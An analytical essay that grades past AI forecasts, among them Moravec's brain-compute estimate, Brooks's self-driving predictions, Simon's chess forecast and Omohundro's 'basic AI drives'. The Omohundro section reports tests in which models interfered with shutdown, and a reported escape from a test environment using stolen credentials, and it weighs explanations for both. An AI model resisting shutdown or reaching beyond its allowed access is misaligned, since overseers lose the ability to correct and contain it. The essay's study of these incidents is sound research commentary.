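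These forecasters and those in the earlier study underestimated how well AI would do on the test and overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory. They could make both mistakes because the test covers only part of the work. Suppose that 40 per cent of novices can find a correct plan, and that 15 per cent of people with a correct plan have the manual skill to carry it out. Then 6 per cent of novices succeed. An AI that gave every novice a perfect plan would raise this to 15 per cent, and further improvement on written tests would not raise it any higher. Someone who had correctly predicted o3's test score might well have made a worse forecast of the trial.

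The novices didn't get perfect plans either. Experts write the questions in tests like this one and use the right technical terms, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In the DNA task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. People with AI asked for their first materials sooner, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. About 40 per cent of them never showed a model a picture of their work. People in both groups said YouTube had helped them most, probably because a video can show hand technique.

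AI seems to help novices much more with work on a computer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet.

After learning the result, forecasters expected that 7 per cent of the AI group would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030, a rise of only four percentage points. They may be right that manual skill will remain the obstacle, but they may also have overcorrected after being too optimistic.

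The institute's two surveys also provide a rough check on forecasts of AI's effect on the world. In the first, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing over 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched the virologists on the test. AI then matched them, but in the second survey the median forecast for a similar disaster in 2028 was still 0.3 per cent, and it fell to 0.2 per cent after the forecasters saw the trial's result. The fivefold increase didn't appear, though this isn't a strict contradiction because the surveys used different samples and definitions. People who thought the milestone was at least five years away may have imagined a much more capable AI than the one that reached it.

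### Hinton and the radiologists

A trial covers a few weeks of work, while professions and industries change over years. Forecasts of these longer-term changes have erred in both directions. Forecasters badly underestimated AI companies' revenue, but the best-known prediction about AI and a profession was an overestimate.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that within five years deep learning would interpret medical scans better than radiologists, though he added that it might take ten.

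Ten years later, hospitals are still training radiologists and want more of them. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group that uses AI widely, had increased its radiology staff by 55 per cent since Hinton's remark. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

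That defence applies better to what AI can do than to its effect on radiologists' work. AI can match radiologists at some narrow tasks, such as looking for one disease in one kind of scan. But radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, discuss the findings with other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for mistakes. If AI makes each scan quicker to read, doctors may also order more scans. Hinton knew far more than most people about how well neural networks would recognise images, but that expertise gave him little insight into how hospitals use radiologists.

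Following his advice would have done harm even if he turns out to be right about the direction of change. Radiologists take many years to train, so a country that had stopped training them in 2016 would be short of them now. This is only one forecast, though, and it is famous partly because it failed.

### Brooks on driverless cars

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who spent much of his career at MIT, has a longer record of predictions, which he grades himself. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions with dates attached about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Many readers at the time thought him a pessimist, but in his eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judges that the predictions have held up well and were, if anything, a little too optimistic.

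Brooks used three labels, which he defines in his first review (Brooks, 2019). NET means an event will happen no earlier than a given year, BY means it will happen by that year, and NIML ("not in my lifetime") means it will not happen before 2050.

Brooks predicted the progress of cars far more accurately than the executives of companies selling them. He kept a list of 20 predictions that executives had made by about 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true, even late. Brooks had said that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company, was operating in five at the end of 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. He had also said that electric cars would not make up 30 per cent of American car sales before 2027, and their share in 2025 was under 8.5 per cent.

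One of his driving predictions is much harder to defend. He predicted that, before 2032, no driverless taxi service would pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked, even in a limited part of one city. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. He doesn't count the prediction as a miss, because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck and because the cars will stop in fewer places than a human driver would. He created a new grade, "hemming and hawing", for such cases.

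Brooks set his strict standard before the service existed, so it was not devised afterwards as an excuse. In 2019 he wrote that driverless meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". Waymo is a borderline case, because its staff tell a car what to do but the car still does the driving. The staff's help matters, however. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, cars waiting for staff to confirm that they could proceed blocked junctions across the city.

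Brooks hasn't applied his standard on remote helpers evenly. In mid-2026, he decided in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that services with remote helpers would count towards his prediction about 50 cities, which was safe whether or not they counted. If he had also counted them for his 2032 prediction, it would probably have failed. He was eight years too cautious for a passenger who wants a ride without a driver, but an investor who wants to know whether Waymo has eliminated the cost of human labour might reasonably agree with him.

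Brooks says that he has never changed the original entries, but the date for the first taxi service with fixed stops is "no earlier than 2022" in the 2019 review and 2021 in both 2026 posts. The difference doesn't affect his verdict, because he thinks that no service has yet been truly driverless.

### Brooks on AI research and robots

Brooks's predictions about AI research are vaguer. The most interesting is that a generally accepted "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that people would already be working on it in 2018. He counts large language models as fulfilling this prediction. They became famous in 2023, and researchers had published the design behind them, the transformer, in June 2017. But he admits that he "had no idea it would be LLMs".

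Even this partial credit seems generous. Language models don't go beyond deep learning, since they are a product of it, as Brooks explains in the same review. It was also safe to predict that the next big thing would already have been published. When a reader asked in 2019 which papers he had in mind, Brooks replied that researchers publish tens of thousands of AI papers a year and that nobody could know which line of work would succeed. He was predicting how long a new idea takes to spread, and he did that well.

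He also predicted that by 2020 the popular press would start to run stories saying that the era of deep learning was over. A few articles would be enough to make that true, but anyone who used the prediction as a guide to the field would have missed deep learning's most productive years so far. He was more accurate in predicting that by 2025 people would be using conversational agents that could keep track of a long context. Chatbots roughly fit that description, though he had expected the technology to spread through devices such as Amazon's Echo speaker.

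The same table covers robots, and his caution about them has held up. He predicted that before 2028 no robot would give elderly people physical help with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, or carry a parcel from a van into a house. In mid-2026 he declared both predictions correct 18 months early, because he had seen no convincing demonstration of either ability. Robots have also progressed more slowly than AI Impacts' respondents expected, so his experience of building them probably helped.

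### Why "no earlier than" is easy to get right

A "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the event happens too soon, so it is correct if the event never happens. A forecaster who says "no earlier than 2030" about ten inventions, nine of which will never work, will be right about at least nine, whatever she knows about the subject. The same would be true if she said 2040.

Of the 18 entries in Brooks's table on cars, 15 give an earliest date and three are marked NIML ("not in my lifetime"). Only one also gives a latest date. A person who knew nothing about cars and said "not before 2050" every time would have done about as well so far under Brooks's definitions. The Waymo service is the one clear case where an informed forecast should have differed from this rule, and Brooks's date was eight years too late unless one accepts his definition.

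Brooks acknowledges that the format of his predictions is lenient. He now thinks his dates for people on Mars were "wildly optimistic", but because he gave only the earliest possible year, he expects to mark them "not wrong" in the 2030s.

Brooks's predictions were still useful in 2018, because executives were promising the same things within a few years and investors were believing them. "Not before 2028" is informative when most people expect 2021, but it is much less useful to someone who needs to know when the technology will arrive. The predictions that include a latest date are a better test of that. Brooks predicted that tourist flights to the edge of space would run more than once a week by 2026, but not before 2022. He was right about the earliest date, but one of the two companies in the business has paused its flights for two years and the other is still building its new craft.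 He also expected a major city to ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, and says that this prediction is in "grave danger".

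## Cases of a right result reached by an unforeseen method

Rodney Brooks predicted that a new idea would transform AI but didn't claim to know what it would be. Other forecasters named a method, and machines later achieved the predicted result, or something close to it, by a different one. The most discussed case is that of Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he argued that machines would match people once computers were as powerful as brains, and he estimated when that would be.

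### Moravec's estimate of the brain

As a student at Stanford in the 1970s, Moravec worked on a wheeled robot that steered by camera. According to a Chinese account of his life, Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), the robot stood still for 10 to 15 minutes while a computer processed the view, then rolled forward a metre and stopped again. The computer did about a million operations a second. His supervisor, John McCarthy of the Dartmouth conference, thought such computers were already fast enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked only some theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec thought they were too slow even for simple vision.

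To find out how much too slow, he had to express the brain's work in computer operations. He chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it fairly well and robot vision programs do a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the calculation. The retina looks for edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

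10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second.

The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Multiplying by size is the weakest part of Moravec's estimate, because it assumes that all brain tissue does as much computation per cubic centimetre as the retina. Moravec could also have multiplied by the number of neurons, which would have given 10¹², since by the essay's figures the brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina. The two results differ by a factor of 100, a gap that computers would close in ten years if their power for the same price doubled every 18 months.

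He then needed to know when that much computing would be cheap. In 1974 he had noticed that the price of a transistor had fallen a hundredfold every decade, from $100 in 1950 to $1 in 1960 and one cent in 1970. For the book he spent months in libraries extending the record back to mechanical calculators and clerks with pen and paper. By 1998 he had data on about 150 machines. Computing capacity had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and roughly every 12 months in the late 1990s.

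If $1,000 bought 10⁹ operations a second in 1998, reaching 10¹⁴ for the same money would take a 100,000-fold improvement, or about 17 doublings. That would take 17 years if the price of computing halved every year, 25 years if it halved every 18 months and 33 years if it halved every two years, which puts the date between 2015 and 2031. Moravec wrote that computers suitable for humanlike robots would appear in the 2020s.

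He had given other dates before. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, lists them himself:

| When he made the forecast | Operations per second needed | Machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips for a few billion dollars, with an effort like the Apollo programme | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | Late 1990s |
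| 1988 | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

He got the first figure by counting switching operations in the brain, and used the retina only from the 1980s. The two early forecasts depended on government spending that never came, so it would be harsh to call them failures. But they also show that his date could move by decades when he changed his mind about who would pay. The last revision hardly moved the date. He had raised the target tenfold and cut the price tenfold, but this was roughly offset because computing had been getting cheaper faster than he had assumed.

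### Which of Moravec's forecasts came true

Moravec's forecasts of the price of computing were very good. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would perform 10¹³ operations a second before 2010. By his account, Virginia Tech passed this mark in 2004 by linking 1,100 Apple computers, for about $6 million. He also predicted that a $1,000 personal computer would reach the same speed by 2030 (in 2004 he remembered the price as $10,000). Graphics cards at around $1,000 already exceed it. Some even reach his later figure of 10¹⁴, counting the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, who prepared *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), calls the 1988 price forecast remarkably accurate.

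It is less clear that the leading AI systems run on the machine he had in mind. A computer that does 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 32 years to do GPT-3's 10²³ training operations, and more than 3,000 years to train GPT-4. Running a trained model takes far less computation. GPT-3 needs about 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations for each fragment of a word, so the same computer could in principle produce nearly 300 fragments a second.

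In a 1998 essay, Moravec predicted that large factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, would do the learning, and that every robot would receive a copy of the result. Companies distribute AI models this way today. But a factory computer of that size would have needed about three years to train GPT-4, so he seems to have underestimated how much computing power training would require. His price forecasts were for the computer that runs the AI, not the one that trains it, and Gwern's list of questions for him includes whether that was the right quantity to forecast.

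The forecast looks weakest on tasks, because Moravec was predicting robots. Platt (1995), in *Superhumanism*, a profile for the magazine Wired, reports that Moravec expected robots capable of complex, general work by 2010, conscious machines by 2030 and human-level intelligence by 2040. Nobody had such robots in 2010, and they are still rare. Moravec recently said that his latest robot vacuum cleaner was the first to do what he had expected of one in the 1980s.

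Language models write, program and solve mathematical problems, so AI can now do much of people's mental work, roughly when predicted. Whether this amounts to human-level intelligence is a separate question. Rapaport's *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) notes that people still disagree about whether language models have passed the Turing test and what passing it would mean. *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026), from a robotics laboratory at Brown University, argues that something profound is missing despite the fluent language.

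Whether Moravec got the date right therefore remains open, and the answer also depends on which of his dates is used. The lines on his 1988 chart cross around 2028, Wired's headline gives 2040, and a passage in Organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s* book gives only "within the next century" for machines becoming as complex as people. A forecaster who has given several dates has a good chance of being right about one of them.

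### What Moravec expected to fill the machines

Moravec left public life in the early 2000s. In April 2026 he agreed to an interview with the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans, whose profile of him appeared in New York magazine that July. Infobae, an Argentine news site, reports that when Kagan-Kans asked whether the 1988 forecast still held, Moravec replied that things were more or less on track and would not take much longer.

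But he had been wrong about the design. He had expected advanced AI to contain modules that engineers would build by hand, each encoding a particular ability or permitting or forbidding some behaviour. (Focus' *Что будут делать люди в 2050 году* recounts that in 1991 Ray Kurzweil, who later expected engineers to copy the brain, spoke of broadening AI by combining separate systems for speech, language and expert decisions.) A language model has no hand-built modules for writing or arithmetic, because those abilities form during training.

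In the 1980s Geoffrey Hinton was developing neural networks down the corridor from Moravec, who considered them a dead end. Moravec told Kagan-Kans he was surprised that Hinton's ideas, which he had thought silly, had passed the Turing test overnight. According to Huxiu, he had seen neural networks as something like a cargo cult, in which people build a bamboo control tower and expect aeroplanes to land, because Hinton was imitating the look of a brain without knowing how one works. The networks worked even though Hinton lacked that knowledge, and nobody today knows enough about brains to copy one either.

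The mistake affected his other forecasts. Moravec had imagined people peacefully handing the world over to robots whose every motive they had written themselves. Developers can't write a network's motives this way, and Moravec now doubts that restrictions on such systems will hold.

In the 1990s, Moravec already expected learning to replace much of the programming done by hand. He wrote in his 1998 essay that most of the content of large robot programs already came from examples, and that learning would become more important as computers grew. He described how programs that read printed text had gone from hand-made detectors for parts of letters to learning everything from samples, and how a speech program had learned from hundreds of hours of recordings. But he did not foresee that a single network, trained mostly on text, would acquire so many abilities at once.

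Moravec's mechanism was therefore only partly right. McCarthy and most of the field thought that AI needed a theory, while Moravec thought it needed cheap computing, and his view has held up much better. Infobae reports that the profile calls his mechanism crude and his estimate of the brain dubious, but credits him for insisting on computing power when few others did.

### Chess

The forecast of a computer chess champion is easier to judge, because everyone agrees what winning means. In November 1957 Herbert Simon predicted in a lecture that a computer would be world champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. He and Allen Newell published the lecture in 1958 as "Heuristic Problem Solving".

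A heuristic, a rule of thumb that usually helps, can save a chess program a lot of work. If each position allows about 30 moves, a program that looks four moves ahead for each side has 30⁸ sequences to examine, or more than 650 billion. A strong human player considers perhaps a hundred positions. Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw therefore wrote a program that suggested moves to serve goals such as protecting the king and controlling the centre, and ignored other moves. They expected a good program to play well for the same reasons a person does.

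By 1967 the best chess programs played like weak amateurs. Playboy's *The Mind Of The Machine* (1968) mentions a game between computers in California and Moscow in which both played so badly that no human could have been helping them. The essay still called it certain that a computer would one day become champion. That same year the chess master David Levy bet McCarthy and the AI researcher Donald Michie that no program would beat him within ten years, and he won the bet in 1978.

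In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no chess program would be able to beat every human player. He thought a program that could do so would have to be generally intelligent, and might well say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He presented this as speculation, but it was a much more specific claim than most about how such a program would have to work.

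In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. It could only play chess. Specialised chips allowed it to examine about 200 million positions a second, more than people had thought possible when Simon gave his lecture. Its engineers had also written thousands of rules, with advice from grandmasters. These heuristics mattered mainly for evaluating positions, and much less for choosing which few to examine.

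Simon was right about the result, but thirty years out on the date and mostly wrong about the method. Hofstadter was wrong, and later said that he used to think chess required thought but had realised that it didn't. The 1968 essay had predicted almost exactly this reply from people who could not accept thinking machines. In Hofstadter's case the reply seems fair, because Deep Blue won without most of what he meant by thought. Kurzweil did best on timing. He predicted in 1990 that a computer would win by 2000, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) recalls.

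Twenty years later, a new result partly supported Simon's view of the method. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions. AlphaZero searched selectively, as Simon had predicted, but it learned its own judgement of which moves deserved attention, whereas he had expected people to write that judgement down.

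Moravec used Deep Blue to support his estimate of the brain's computing power. He rated Deep Blue's chips as equal to an ordinary computer doing 3 × 10¹² operations a second, one thirtieth of his figure for a person, and thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about one thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is a weak test of the estimate, because Moravec's essay doesn't measure how efficiently Kasparov's brain played chess, and if Deep Blue had needed ten times the power, a figure of one third would have sounded plausible too.

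### Who expected deep learning

Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers by adjusting the strength of the connections between artificial neurons to improve the output. For decades, few researchers pursued it. Hinton recalls in an interview with the magazine Persuasion that almost everybody based AI on logic, because they thought reasoning was what made people special.

The statistician I. J. Good was an early exception, who did better on the method than on the timing. His 1964 paper on "ultraintelligent" machines, reviewed by jefftk (2026) in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, is famous for the idea that a machine smarter than any person could design still better machines. Good also leaned towards building such a machine around an artificial neural network with a great many parts working at once, and he thought it more likely than not that someone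 would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. Similarly, the emphasis on computing power in Biological Anchors held up better than its predicted date.

Twenty years later Hinton made a similar case to the journalist Robert Wright. In a book excerpt published by Fortune (2026), Wright remembers him saying that the strength of networks would lie in patterns of connection, not in the formal manipulation of symbols. That was a forecast about design, and even fewer people held the further belief that existing kinds of network would keep improving if people made them bigger. Those who did included Jürgen Schmidhuber, a Swiss-based researcher, and later Ilya Sutskever, who helped build the image program AlexNet and then co-founded OpenAI.

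Gwern, who was slow to accept the idea himself, has tried to explain why so many people rejected it. According to gwern, in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, the field was caught in a trap:

- When computers are slow and data are scarce, a researcher gets better results by building in human knowledge. General learning methods look worse, even if they would win with more computing.
- Because they look worse, few people fund or study them. Nobody can show that they improve with size, since nobody can afford to try it.
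- Finding the right techniques takes many failed attempts, and each attempt is expensive until hardware becomes cheap.
- In the end computing is so cheap that a researcher with almost no budget can make the attempts, and progress seems sudden.

AlexNet fits this account well. It beat every rival at recognising images in 2012, after being trained on two graphics cards made for video games. It also fits Moravec's essay, in which he wrote that nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one human and that AI would have to wait for affordable machines. Gwern counts Moravec among the few who predicted how things would go. Gwern's judgement is right about computing and learning, but it is awkward given Moravec's opinion of Hinton's networks.

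Gwern's explanation makes the field's mistake understandable, but it doesn't show how an outsider should have known that this neglected method was the good one, a weakness he partly admits. Anyone whose method has failed can say that it only needs more computing, and most of them will be wrong. Gwern looked for a graph that should have convinced him in the 1990s or earlier and couldn't think of one. He also claims that networks could not have succeeded decades sooner, which nobody can check.

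In *What has surprised me in computer technology* (2022), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, responds to friends who claimed that people in 1980 or 1990 would have been amazed by the AI systems of 2022. He writes that the systems' abilities would have impressed but not astonished him, particularly if he had also seen their strange mistakes. He would have been more surprised that developers started with almost no built-in knowledge and trained the systems on vast quantities of data.

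Davis had not expected learning from large collections of text to win out over reasoning with symbols, and he still finds it counterintuitive, though he thinks it had won by 2000. He had also been telling everyone that the Winograd Schema Challenge would not be solved until researchers returned to methods based on explicit knowledge. The challenge consists of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", and asks what is too big. In May 2019 he was startled when a colleague emailed him that a language model had scored 75 per cent. Within three years the best systems scored above 90 per cent.

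Davis wrote from memory and accepts that hindsight may have coloured his account, but he also reports wrong predictions. He told his wife around 1984 that they wouldn't live to see video on demand, and in 2010 he would have bet heavily against a computer winning the quiz show Jeopardy! within ten years. IBM's Watson won it in 2011.

He also points out that the recent successes in language and vision all depended on the World Wide Web, and he knows of nobody who foresaw how widely people would adopt it or how much they would write for strangers. Someone predicting ChatGPT's method in 1985 would have had to predict the web too. Moravec's calculation didn't include a supply of text.

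### What the laboratories planned

Even the companies that built today's systems had expected to use a different method. In the 2010s, DeepMind and OpenAI put much of their effort into reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a reward, such as points in a game. DeepMind's first famous program learned 49 Atari games from only the picture and the score, and on 29 of them it scored more than three-quarters as much as a professional tester. DeepMind's later programs beat the best Go players and reached the top league in StarCraft.

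One idea was that an agent good at enough different games and simulated worlds would become good at things in general. In 2021, a year after GPT-3 came out, David Silver and three colleagues with ties to DeepMind argued in "Reward is enough" that a strong enough learner, pursuing reward in a rich environment, could develop perception, language and general intelligence without anyone designing these separately.

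In June 2016 OpenAI announced four technical goals: a way to measure progress, a household robot, an agent with a useful understanding of language, and a single agent that could solve many kinds of game. That December it released Universe, which let agents practise on about a thousand games and websites, using a screen, keyboard and mouse as a person would. In 2019 its program OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2.

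Language was one of several goals on OpenAI's 2016 list. The company's first GPT model, in 2018, was trained to predict the next word in a large collection of books, and it did well on a range of language tasks with little further training. OpenAI made the next two models much larger. By 2021 it had closed its robotics team, and it has still not produced the household robot on the 2016 list.

Parts of the game-playing plan later worked. Developers now use reinforcement learning to make language models better at mathematics and programming, and agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen do roughly what Universe was intended for. The laboratories had expected agents to learn to act first and pick up language later, but it turned out to be far easier to start with a model that had already learned from text. An agent starting from nothing has to discover by trial and error what a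 button is for, which a language model has already learned from its training data.

The researchers who planned this work were among the best-informed people in the world. They could also choose what to build next, whereas Simon and Moravec could not direct the whole field. They changed direction when they saw results. The forecast that mattered most to them was wrong for several years, but this did them surprisingly little harm.

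### Omohundro on shutdown and resources

Unlike Moravec, Simon and the laboratories, who predicted abilities, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a prediction in 2008 about how AI systems would behave. His paper "The Basic AI Drives" claims that systems with almost any goal will tend to protect themselves and gather resources, unless their designers take care to prevent it. His example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. Without precautions, he wrote, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety.

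The robot can have a reason to resist being switched off even if nobody programs it to fear death. Suppose it counts each win as one point and expects to win 100 more games if it keeps running. It would score no more points if switched off, so it should resist whenever the expected gain from resisting is greater than the expected loss. More computing power would help it win more games, so it has a reason to acquire that too. The same reasoning applies to nearly any goal, because very few goals are easier for a robot to reach when it is switched off or short of resources.

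In 2025 the AI safety group Palisade Research tested a similar case. It gave models simple math problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next one. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade added an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 still interfered in 7. The goal was trivial, as in Omohundro's example, and no one had asked the model to protect itself.

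In 2026, Infobae reported that two OpenAI models, one of them GPT-5.6 Sol, had escaped an isolated test environment by finding a weakness in the network and using stolen credentials. METR investigated the attack on the company Hugging Face that followed and concluded that it was aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. Omohundro's claim about resources would lead one to expect this behavior, since access to other machines was useful for a goal that had nothing to do with them.

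Other researchers explain the same behaviour without assuming a general drive. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind re-examined the shutdown experiment and found that the models had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. Palisade later found that clearer wording reduced the resistance in most models but did not eliminate it in all. Palisade has suggested that training may be responsible, because developers reward models for solving problems and may unintentionally reward them for getting around obstacles.

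Resistance to shutdown could also be imitation, since language models learn from text that includes many stories about machines refusing to be switched off. In Palisade's tests, models resisted more often when told that they would never run again. Either explanation could account for this, because a permanent shutdown hinders a goal-seeking system more than a brief one and is also more familiar from science fiction. A better test would vary only whether the shutdown interferes with the task. A system following Omohundro's logic should have little reason to resist once its work is finished, while one imitating a story might resist anyway.

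The explanation from training is partly compatible with Omohundro's. If rewarding a system for finishing tasks leads it to resist a shutdown so it can finish one, then training has produced the kind of goal-seeking system he described. He was less accurate about how such a system would arise. He imagined systems that calculate the value of every outcome and rewrite their own code to pursue it more efficiently, but language models work nothing like that internally.

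Sceptics doubt how much the incidents mean. In the podcast interview *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann 2026), Kaplan rejects the alarming conclusions that others have drawn from them. Models also accept shutdown in the great majority of ordinary uses. This doesn't refute Omohundro's claim, because he allowed for designers who take precautions. That exception makes the claim hard to refute with any evidence, and it can't be judged on timing because he gave no date.

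### The cases side by side

As with Dreyfus, people remember most of these forecasts because later events made them interesting, so the cases do not show how often forecasters predict the right result but the wrong method. In the table below, "open" means that the forecast is not yet due or that the evidence on it is still disputed.

| Case | Result | Date | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine | Open | Wrong (before 2000) | Open, though neural networks now lead the field |
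| Simon: a computer chess champion | Right | Wrong by 30 years | Wrong (few positions, chosen by hand-written rules) |
| Hofstadter: no unbeatable program that only plays chess | Wrong | None given | Wrong (general intelligence) |
| Moravec: brain-scale computing at a low price | Right | Right | Right (a steady fall in cost) |
| Moravec: machines with human-level intelligence | Open | Open (about 2028 to 2040) | Right on computing power, wrong on hand-built modules |
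| Hinton: neural networks instead of symbols | Right | None given | Right |
| DeepMind and OpenAI: general AI from game-playing agents | Open | None fixed | Wrong on the order, open on the role of reinforcement learning |
| Omohundro: goal-seeking systems resist shutdown and gather resources | Open | None given | Open |

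## Why results can be easier to foresee than methods

Simon expected people to write a chess program's judgement by hand, and Moravec expected engineers to build an AI's abilities module by module. Both predicted the result more accurately than the method. This is partly because a result is always at least as likely as the same result achieved by a particular method. Someone who gives machines a 60 per cent chance of translating novels by 2030 can't give them more than a 60 per cent chance of doing it with hand-written grammar rules.

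The number of possible methods only partly explains why methods can be harder to foresee than results. Even with just two broad options, writing a machine's abilities by hand or letting it learn them, most of the field wrongly favored the first for decades.

### Several routes to one result

Several methods can often produce the same result. Suppose five groups are trying to build the machine that translates novels, each by a different method. Each has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding by 2030, regardless of whether the others succeed. The chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, which leaves a 67 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. A forecaster can therefore reasonably expect the machine by 2030 while thinking that each method will probably fail.

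She will find it much harder to predict which method will succeed first. If the five are equally promising, she has one chance in five of picking the right one, even if someone succeeds. Her chance of being right about both the machine and the method is about 13 per cent.

The 67 per cent depends heavily on the routes being independent. Suppose instead that all five methods need much cheaper computers, and that there is a 50 per cent chance of getting them. If each method still has a 20 per cent chance overall, it must have a 40 per cent chance when computers are cheap and none when they aren't. The chance of at least one success is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵), or 46 per cent. It falls further as the shared obstacle gets harder:

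| Chance of cheap computers | Each method's chance if computers are cheap | Chance that at least one method works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 67% |
| 80% | 25% | 61% |
| 50% | 40% | 46% |
| 25% | 80% | 25% |

Each method has the same 20 per cent chance overall in every row. By the last row, having five methods is barely better than having one.

If different methods face the same obstacle, a forecaster can learn more by studying that obstacle than by comparing the methods. Moravec did roughly this when he studied the price of computing power, which every approach to AI needed. This helps explain how he forecast so well with a mistaken idea of the design.

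This argument is easy to misuse, though, because the chance for each route is a guess, and people who break an outcome into many possibilities tend to guess too high. Around the time of Quebec's referendum on independence, Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up. Collins reports that their probabilities for the simple question added up to 1, as they should. When Tetlock divided the question into detailed scenarios, with different election results and economic conditions, the probabilities added up to 1.58 on average. For the foxes, usually the better forecasters, the total was 2.09. Even after the numbers were adjusted to add up to 1, the foxes were no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

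Tetlock's scenarios ruled each other out, while several research methods can all succeed, so the cases aren't quite the same. But if a forecaster had inflated her five estimates by the same factor of 1.58, each method's real chance would be about 13 per cent, and the chance of at least one success would be 49 per cent instead of 67 per cent. She may also have left out methods that nobody has thought of yet, which would make the result more likely. It is hard to know which error is larger.

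### Trends that outlast their techniques

Some results, such as the cost of a solar panel, are totals to which many techniques contribute. A total is usually steadier than its parts because good and bad luck in the parts partly cancel. Suppose engineers make 25 small improvements to a product each year, and each saves 1 per cent of the cost, give or take 1 per cent. Any one improvement might save nothing, but if they are independent, together they save 25 per cent, give or take only 5. This is because the uncertainty in a sum of independent amounts grows with the square root of their number.

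Engineers also look for a new technique when an old one stops producing gains, as long as customers will pay for the improvement. The trend can therefore continue for decades while the techniques behind it change completely.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how far such trends can be trusted. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen. For the other 53, they made forecasts as if from past years, assuming that the average rate of the five most recent yearly changes would continue. They then compared these 6,391 forecasts, which reached up to 20 years ahead, with the actual costs.

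They treated cost as a random walk with a trend:

log of next year's cost = log of this year's cost + trend + random shock

Shocks don't fade in this model, because each year starts from wherever the last one ended. Forecasts should therefore get worse with distance. If a forecaster looks τ years ahead and has estimated the trend from m yearly changes, the average squared error should grow in proportion to

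τ + τ²/m

The τ comes from the accumulating shocks, and τ²/m comes from misjudging the trend. With five yearly changes, the formula gives 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 30 for one ten years ahead. The squared error is therefore 25 times as large for the ten-year forecast, and the typical error is five times as large.

The real errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted at every distance. Farmer and Lafond found that shocks in the same direction tend to follow each other, and once they allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the real ones well. But they chose the strength of this effect to fit the errors, which makes the match a little less impressive. When they estimated the strength from the cost records instead, the effect was weaker and the predicted errors didn't fit the real ones.

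After inflation, solar modules became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013. From the records since 1980, Farmer and Lafond calculated about a 5 per cent chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. They didn't need to know how anyone would make the modules cheaper, and made their forecasts with "no direct information about the underlying technology-specific stories".

Their choice of technologies probably makes trends look more reliable than they are. They used the complete records to decide which 13 to drop, but a forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies would stop improving. Nuclear power, which became more expensive, was one of the 13. Most of the remaining 53 are chemicals, and many of the chemical records come from a book published in 1972, just before the oil crisis raised the price of the industry's main raw material.

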